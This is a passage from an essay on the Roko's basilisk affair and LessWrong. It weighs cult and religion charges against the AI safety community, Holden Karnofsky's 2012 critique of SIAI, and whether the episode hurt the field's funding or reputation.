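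Van Geuns also thinks the phrase "secular religion" should prompt questions rather than end the argument. In 1904 Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", openly hoped eugenics would become a religion. Van Geuns finds something similar in the promises of the investor Marc Andreessen and of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres's life also complicates the charge. Torres grew up among evangelical Christians who expected the end of the world, joined the New Atheists, then came to hope for an age of intelligence and finally turned against that hope. Van Geuns believes the same longing for a better future attracts people to all of these.

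Most of her examples are of people selling AI, so companies racing to build superintelligence are now likened to a religion, as are the people trying to stop them. Moynihan mentions commentators who called the quarrel between the two sides a "religious schism". If both sides resemble religions, the resemblance can't show which is right.

A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues avoids the problem by leaving religion out. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and have spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. This description explains more about how ideas from LessWrong reached governments than a comparison with a church does, and it applies to successful scientific movements as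 well as mistaken ones.

### Members who saw the danger of a cult

Rationalists had worried about becoming a cult well before the basilisk. Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" that any group with a shared purpose drifts in that direction unless its members keep working against it.

Some readers thought LessWrong was like a cult. The 2016 survey asked what had been wrong with the site at its peak, and the organiser sorted the written answers by theme. Ten people complained of a "personality cult" and nine, under a separate heading about the community, called it "cultish". More people mentioned narrow scholarship (20), arrogance (16) or groupthink (11), while 13 said there had been no problem with the site's philosophy.

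Very few survey respondents made either complaint about a cult, but most people don't fill in an optional box. The organiser had also forgotten to ask what was good about the community, and warned that the sorting of answers was rough. The answers show that the charge had some support among readers, but not how much.

One respondent came close to Singler's view, writing that the basilisk "suddenly presents a sort of 'Rational Devil'" to go with the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah". Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, went further in 2025, after killings that news reports linked to the Zizians. She told NBC News that believing AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone is already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Whether or not the belief is true, people who hold it can come to feel that ordinary obligations no longer matter.

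The fear of being called a cult may have contributed to the ban. One LessWrong member, who admitted to speculating, suggested that Yudkowsky had imagined two to four frightened readers selling their possessions, leaving their jobs and giving everything to SIAI. The member argued that organisations that monitor cults would then have had good reason to list SIAI as one, which would have hurt it far more than mockery did. Another member replied that a leader would himself be "cultish as hell" if he hid such a motive from members.

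The usual marks of a cult are a leader nobody can contradict, isolation from outsiders and severe consequences for leaving. Yudkowsky had unusual power over the forum, and some members deferred to him. But others criticised him there for years, often with other members' approval, and the main writers left for their own blogs without losing their friends or readers. The cult charge is more plausible for small groups within the community whose members lived or worked together in secrecy. The former MIRI researcher's account of 2017 describes some of this, and the Zizians were an extreme case.

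### Spending weirdness points

Effective altruists and rationalists had a theory that listeners will put up with only a few odd beliefs or habits before they stop taking a person seriously. In a 2014 LessWrong post, Peter Hurford described this as having a limited number of "weirdness points" and argued that someone with an important but strange message should be conventional in other ways. He advised readers to dress well and, where possible, to ask for a more ordinary policy that would do almost as much good.

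By this reasoning, the basilisk affair badly hurt SIAI, which needed people to accept one strange idea, that a machine might end humanity. The affair associated SIAI with a second strange idea that hardly anyone there believed. Hurford's advice also assumes that people risk only their own credibility, but Roko and Yudkowsky damaged everyone's, including that of researchers who had never heard of acausal blackmail.

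But each odd association may reduce people's tolerance by less than the one before. If each makes a listener 20% less likely to hear someone out, the first reduces the chance from 100% to 80%, while the fifth reduces it only from 41% to 33%. A group already considered strange would then lose less from each addition. By 2010 SIAI's supporters were known for wanting to freeze their bodies after death and for fearing superintelligence, so the people most easily put off may already have stopped listening.

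Strangeness can also attract the right people. Someone who insisted on respectable ideas was unlikely to study the dangers of superintelligence in 2000, and many readers found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Advocates who hide their odder views also risk looking dishonest when somebody finds an old post. Hurford's advice suits a campaigner speaking to a legislature better than a forum for examining unusual arguments.

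### What a serious critic objected to

In May 2012, less than two years after the deletion, SIAI received the most important outside criticism of its early history. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, explained in a long LessWrong post why he would not recommend SIAI, and his case did not depend on the basilisk.

Karnofsky's main objections were about the substance of SIAI's work. He thought that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had a proof of its safety, because they might have made a mistake. He also thought SIAI had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which reports them and leaves the decision to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. He also argued that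 SIAI's picture of the future needed many separate things to be true, and so was less likely than it sounded. Yudkowsky had made the same point about detailed stories in his 2009 talk on the conjunction fallacy.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and had produced little that outsiders could test. Its staff seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, but had achieved little to prove it. Someone had also stolen a large sum from the organisation. A donor would have good reason to ask about all of these problems at any charity.

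LessWrong members made Karnofsky's post criticizing SIAI one of the highest-scoring on the site, and SIAI's leaders replied at length. Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI and went on to lead the Open Philanthropy Project, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million the following year, while still expressing strong reservations about its research. He had based his criticism on the quality of SIAI's arguments and results, so new evidence could change his mind. Someone who had dismissed SIAI because of an embarrassing forum post would not have had that reason to reconsider.

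### Looking for the damage

Nobody seems to have measured whether the basilisk affair deterred researchers or donors, and the evidence that it did is anecdotal. One student reconsidered a $100 donation to SIAI in 2012, but was objecting to Yudkowsky's proposed rule on discussing violence. The 2016 survey can't settle the question because it would have missed people who had been put off entirely. The basilisk was a minor grievance among respondents, and the organiser seems to have found only two written complaints about it.

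The complaint that ridicule had crowded out better ideas about acausal trade is the best evidence of intellectual harm. Bensinger raised a related worry in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He thought that Slate and RationalWiki had given the impression that only hobbyists discuss decision theory, when academic philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. He compared this to an article attacking string theory for people who have never heard of it. Even if the theory is wrong, he argued, the article shouldn't suggest that only hobbyists on a physics forum discuss it.

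A young philosopher might well avoid acausal blackmail as a thesis topic for fear of ridicule, but such a choice leaves no record, so it is hard to tell whether ridicule slowed the field. Work on the subject did continue, including the Effective Altruism Foundation's research on threats by powerful AIs.

Donations are easier to trace. In January 2015, six months after Slate's article and two months after the xkcd comic, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI came soon afterwards. Ridicule therefore did not keep AI safety from getting serious money, though it may have deterred other donors.

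Ridicule most clearly harmed discussion on LessWrong itself. One member observed that people now brought up the basilisk more often to dismiss the whole site than to discuss the idea, which made even members who had never believed it defensive. The member admitted to feeling defensive too. The critic in that exchange insisted that outsiders were entitled to judge a community by its declared policies, and the ban was still in force. This argument was reasonable at the time, but it became much weaker once the ban had ended and the survey had shown how few people thought Roko was right.

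### The basilisk as ammunition

Critics kept using the basilisk story anyway. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, an attack on AI "doomers", concedes that some of them reject every version of the basilisk, but still treats it as evidence of how they think. Such an argument leaves its targets no way to answer, because denying the belief makes no difference.

The blog post *Why Peter Thiel embraced Roko’s Basilisk* (World of Weird Things, 2025) rests on even less evidence. The writer asks what disaster the investor Peter Thiel could mean when he talks about doomsday, and says the basilisk is "the only thing that comes to mind". This is a guess, though an understandable one, since Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years.

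More careful writers can overreach too. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats Roko's argument and Way of the Future as "literal" examples of religious belief, though it anticipates objections. Way of the Future was a church that a former Google engineer founded to worship AI, whereas Roko didn't want anyone to build the AI he described.

This kind of mockery moves attention from a claim to the people who make it. Defector's article used the basilisk this way against two Anthropic engineers, though their warning about AI did not depend on it. A reader who finds the basilisk absurd can then reject the warning without considering the evidence about current AI systems.

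This tactic works less well when the warning comes from someone with no connection to LessWrong. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that AI could soon be improving itself without human direction. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated the same possibility on a blog in 2008. Burnham's agreement doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, but anyone who opposes controls on AI now has to explain why it won't improve itself in this way, or why people would stay in charge if it did.
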